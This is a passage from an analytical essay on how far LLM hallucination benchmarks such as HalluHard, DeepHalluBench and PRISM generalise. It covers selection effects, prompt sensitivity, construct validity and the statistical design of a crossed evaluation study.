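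The average also mixes two units. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that fail the check. In programming, it is the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, function or installation command. If every response made five independent claims, each with a 30.6% chance of being unsupported, 84% of responses would contain at least one unsupported claim. The lower figures for programming therefore don't show that models are more reliable there, and the 53% threshold counts one faulty response the same as one faulty claim.

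The effect of web search varies too. It cut Claude's rate on research questions by 54 points but didn't lower its rate in programming. It halved GPT's rate in programming and made almost no difference in law.

The fifteen configurations without search give a better idea of what carries over. The domain accounts for about 78% of the variance in their 60 published rates, the model for 14%, and everything else for 8%, including chance and models that do unusually well or badly in one domain. A rate measured in one of these domains is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, but the rankings are much more stable. Rank correlations between law, research and medicine range from 0.88 to 0.96, and those between programming and the other three from 0.72 to 0.86. However, the fifteen include both very small models and flagships, so their rankings would agree more easily than those of close competitors.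 There are also exceptions, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which came ninth in law and last in programming.

Results vary even within programming. GPT-5 invented something in 28.7% of its Python responses and 63.3% of its Scala responses. Extended reasoning lowered this rate for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in Elixir, R and Scala but raised it in Python, by 6 and 7 points respectively. Each language has only about 150 responses per model, so either increase could be due to chance. Over a conversation, rates rose from turn to turn in law but fell in programming.

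### Questions chosen because they cause errors

Hallucination rates from DeepHalluBench are also hard to generalise, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions that provoke errors. Besides the 25 questions without an answer, they took from each of three existing benchmarks the 25 candidate questions on which two open-source agents had the highest average hallucination scores. They call the result a stress test.

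Suppose agents hallucinate in 5% of their claims on 900 candidate questions and in 40% on another 100. If each question produces the same number of claims, the average over all the candidates is 8.5%, but a benchmark made from the worst 100 would give a rate of 40%. Reweighting the questions, as in Lin and colleagues' formula for importance sampling, can't recover the 8.5% because the benchmark includes none of the other 900. The candidates also came from benchmarks, so even a random sample of them wouldn't represent what users ask.

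How the questions were selected can also affect rankings. Zhan and colleagues selected them using two agents that are not among the six systems they tested, so no tested system faced questions chosen for its own failures. Using two agents also makes it less likely that the questions exploit one agent's peculiarities. But errors that only commercial agents make would have had little influence on the selection, so a system prone to them may look better than it should.

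The benchmark can still show that a failure exists and help explain it. To estimate how common the failure is, researchers would need to run the same agents and judge on a random sample of real requests.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether models hallucinate more about obscure real things or invented ones. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 each on extremely obscure or invented facts in history, geography and science, and 100 each on artworks and research papers. Half of the artwork and paper questions concern real but little-known items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other half concern invented ones. Both halves use the same question templates. One question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian",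 which doesn't exist.

For both artworks and papers, models gave more false answers about the real items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves enough for the model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. A guess about a real item also has some chance of being correct. *HalluLens* reports a similar pattern for invented entities.

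This explanation may apply more widely than any of HalluHard's rates. It held in two unrelated fields when the form of the question was kept constant, and researchers can test it elsewhere, for example with minor court rulings or rarely used software packages. It would also explain why, in nearly every configuration, models make the fewest errors in Python, the most widely documented of the four languages.

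However, the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that models recognise invented titles by their style. A stricter version would give invented papers titles that experts can't tell from real ones. The result also doesn't show that models reliably reject false premises. Gemini's research agent rejected none of the unanswerable questions in DeepHalluBench, which change one detail in a description of something real. The agent can still find plenty of information about the real thing, so this failure is compatible with the original explanation, although a research agent differs in many ways from a model answering from memory.

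Extended reasoning, a possible remedy, generalised less well across models. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with it than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) is more tightly controlled and makes models choose between fixed options to isolate why they fail. Such tests are good for telling possible explanations apart, but they are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in use, because users rarely supply a list of possible answers.

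### Stable scores, unstable answers

An average can stay the same while the errors behind it change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different forms, for example with the options in another order. They used eight benchmarks and measured two properties:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of a benchmark's questions on which at least two prompts lead the model to different answers.
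- **Self-consistency** is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer on a given question.

They count a question as prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and as prompt-sensitive otherwise. Suppose a model gives one answer under nine prompts and another under the tenth. Its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the question counts as prompt-agnostic, although it still adds to the ambiguity. If the split is eight to two, self-consistency falls to 0.68 and the question counts as prompt-sensitive.

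The table shows three of the models on TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3% | 19.6% | 28.2% | 50.1% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 56.4% |

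On Med-HALT, accuracy varied by only about half a point between prompts, but the models changed their answers to more than half the questions. On TruthfulQA, the models mostly repeated the same errors across prompts. Two benchmarks with similar accuracy can therefore measure different problems. Checking whether a model is uncertain may catch errors that change with the prompt, but correcting persistent errors requires better training data or an outside source. Ganesh and colleagues found that hallucination detectors mostly detect inconsistency, so a detector that works well on medical guesses may miss common misconceptions.

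They also show why the kind of error a model makes matters to users. In a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, one version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the options were reordered. Another version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

The study is limited evidence about current chatbots because the three models in the table are old. Their accuracy on Med-HALT is not far above the 25% that guessing would achieve on four-option questions, so unstable answers are unsurprising. Ambiguity can only rise as researchers add prompts, so values from studies with different numbers of prompts aren't comparable. In an open conversation, a researcher would also need a judge to decide whether two answers agree. Still, anyone who explains a model's failures from one set of wrong answers should first check that the model still gets those questions wrong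 when they are reworded.

### Knowledge, reasoning and instructions

A model may also give a wrong answer because it learned something false, never learned the fact, reasoned badly or ignored an instruction. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tests these causes separately, with 9,448 questions in 65 tasks. For example, it tests reasoning with problems that contain all the necessary facts, and missing knowledge with questions about recent news, private information and fictional entities. The table shows the failure rates of four of the 24 models.

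| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% | 29.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest average of all 24 models, but GPT-5.2 does better on missing knowledge and Gemini 3 Pro does better on reasoning and instructions. The models' ranking on wrong knowledge was most similar to their ranking on reasoning and least similar to their ranking on instructions.

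Improvements didn't carry over either. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems, its failure rate in mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its failure rate rose from 43.2% to 67.0% for wrong knowledge and from 35.3% to 61.9% for instructions. This result comes from one small model and one training set, but it shows that testing a remedy only on the failure it targets can miss large increases in other failures.

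Wu and colleagues call all four failures hallucinations, but under a definition based on unsupported claims, an answer that exceeds a word limit isn't a hallucination. For open-ended tasks, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and their "hallucination rate" is the percentage of points lost. An answer that scores 4 loses 20% of its points whatever its fault, so the rate is not a count of false claims.

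*PRISM* also separates causes imperfectly, because outsiders don't know exactly what a model has learned. Its recent news dates from March to November 2025, but Fan and colleagues list GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as the end of August 2025, so the model may have learned some of the news that the benchmark treats as missing knowledge. News makes up only about 13% of the questions in that category, so this overlap probably explains little of the model's low rate.

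### Whether hallucination benchmarks measure the same thing

These differences raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) separates several parts of it. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the property. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those from tests of different properties. A hallucination benchmark that ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does may be measuring general ability.

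Benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same thing. *HalluLens* argues that TruthfulQA measures factuality rather than hallucination, because many of the errors it detects are human falsehoods that models learned from their training data. Ganesh and colleagues found persistent errors on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with this argument.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, grouping the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. The study covered only single-turn tasks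 with automatic scoring, so it doesn't show whether interactive benchmarks agree with one another.

The evidence on hallucination benchmarks in particular is thinner:

- *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared fixed hallucination tests with newly generated ones. The two put models in the same order in 77.9% of 190 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some models moved by five or more places. Declining to answer was rare (2.3% on average), so the treatment of abstentions had little effect on the new test's ranking.
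- *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that models which wrote more accurate descriptions of entities in Chinese were also better at locating hallucinations in text, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper suggests that both tasks rely on memory for facts. If the figure rests on all 14 of its models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95.
- Seven models appear in both HalluHard and *PRISM* with matching settings. Their average scores without search have a rank correlation of 0.71. GPT-5.2 with reasoning comes first of the seven on HalluHard and fourth on *PRISM*.

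This level of agreement is enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to choose between two leading models.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure different things, because random error also lowers it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a score as a mixture of the underlying ability, peculiarities of the questions and errors of measurement. The classical formula for the effect of such errors is

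observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models. If both reliabilities are 0.7, even two tests of the same property will correlate at only 0.7. Low precision is a practical problem. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), only 3.3% of model pairs differed clearly enough to separate, so the paper uses its test to study patterns across the whole group instead of ranking individual models.

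### A study that varies one thing at a time

Published benchmarks usually differ in domain, simulated user, judge and scoring rule at once, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the model ranking. A crossed study would test every model in every domain with every user simulator, and have every judge grade every conversation.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, provides a partial template. The study covers 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), four sets of questions and nine judges, with three repeats of each judgment. Extending the approach to domains and simulators gives a simplified formula for the error variance of a model's average score relative to the other models:

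*V* = σ²_domain/*D* + σ²_user/*U* + σ²_judge/*J* + σ²_conversation/*N*.

*D*, *U* and *J* are the numbers of domains, user simulators and judges, and *N* is the number of conversations per model. The first three variances measure how much the choice of domain, simulator or judge favours some models over others. A judge that prefers a particular model's style therefore adds to σ²_judge, but one that is equally strict with every model does not. The smallest difference between two models that the study could reliably detect is about 1.96√(2*V*).

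For example, a study might cover 8 models, 4 domains, 50 opening questions per domain and 3 simulators, with two runs of each combination. That makes 9,600 conversations, or 1,200 per model. All the judges can read the same transcripts, so adding a judge requires no new conversations. If three judges each check one claim in each of three turns per conversation, they make 86,400 checks, not far above the 76,500 that HalluHard's design allows.

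In the table below, σ²_domain is 40, roughly the variance left over in HalluHard's results without search. The values for users (9) and judges (16) are assumptions, and the value for conversations (980) is based on an assumed hallucination rate of 30% and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between claims.

| Domains | Simulators | Judges | Conversations per model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
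| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 16.6 points |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4,800 | 16.4 points |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1,200 | 12.1 points |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1,200 | 10.4 points |

With these values, four times as many conversations would make almost no difference, while more simulators, judges and domains would help considerably. The best design would be different with other values, which a crossed pilot study could measure before a full benchmark is built. The domain term matters only for claims about untested uses. A law firm that wants to know which model is better at law can leave the term out and use only legal questions.

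Anand found that reliability depended on both the judges and their grading instructions. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, a single judge could not achieve a reliability above 0.60 however many questions it graded. The limit rose to 0.80 when he used only the six current judges. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with a general rubric, but 3 with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers. These judges rated overall quality, and judges may disagree less when checking a claim against a source.

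The designers also have to decide whether to vary the prompt wording. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that three prompting strategies added little variance compared with other sources, which suggests that wording can be a low priority in a study of averages. A study of individual errors would still need several wordings, because changes in wording often changed the answers on Med-HALT. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that more questions, wordings or repeats can't average out the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method. Researchers have to repeat the analysis with another method and report how much the result changes.

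Repeated judgments also need a check that each reply is newly generated. In Anand's study, 99.8% of them were at first exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier replies. A log of response identifiers exposed the copying. Without it, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

A crossed study measures disagreement among its judges or simulators, so it can't detect an error they all share. It therefore still needs some conversations with human users and some human labels in every domain.
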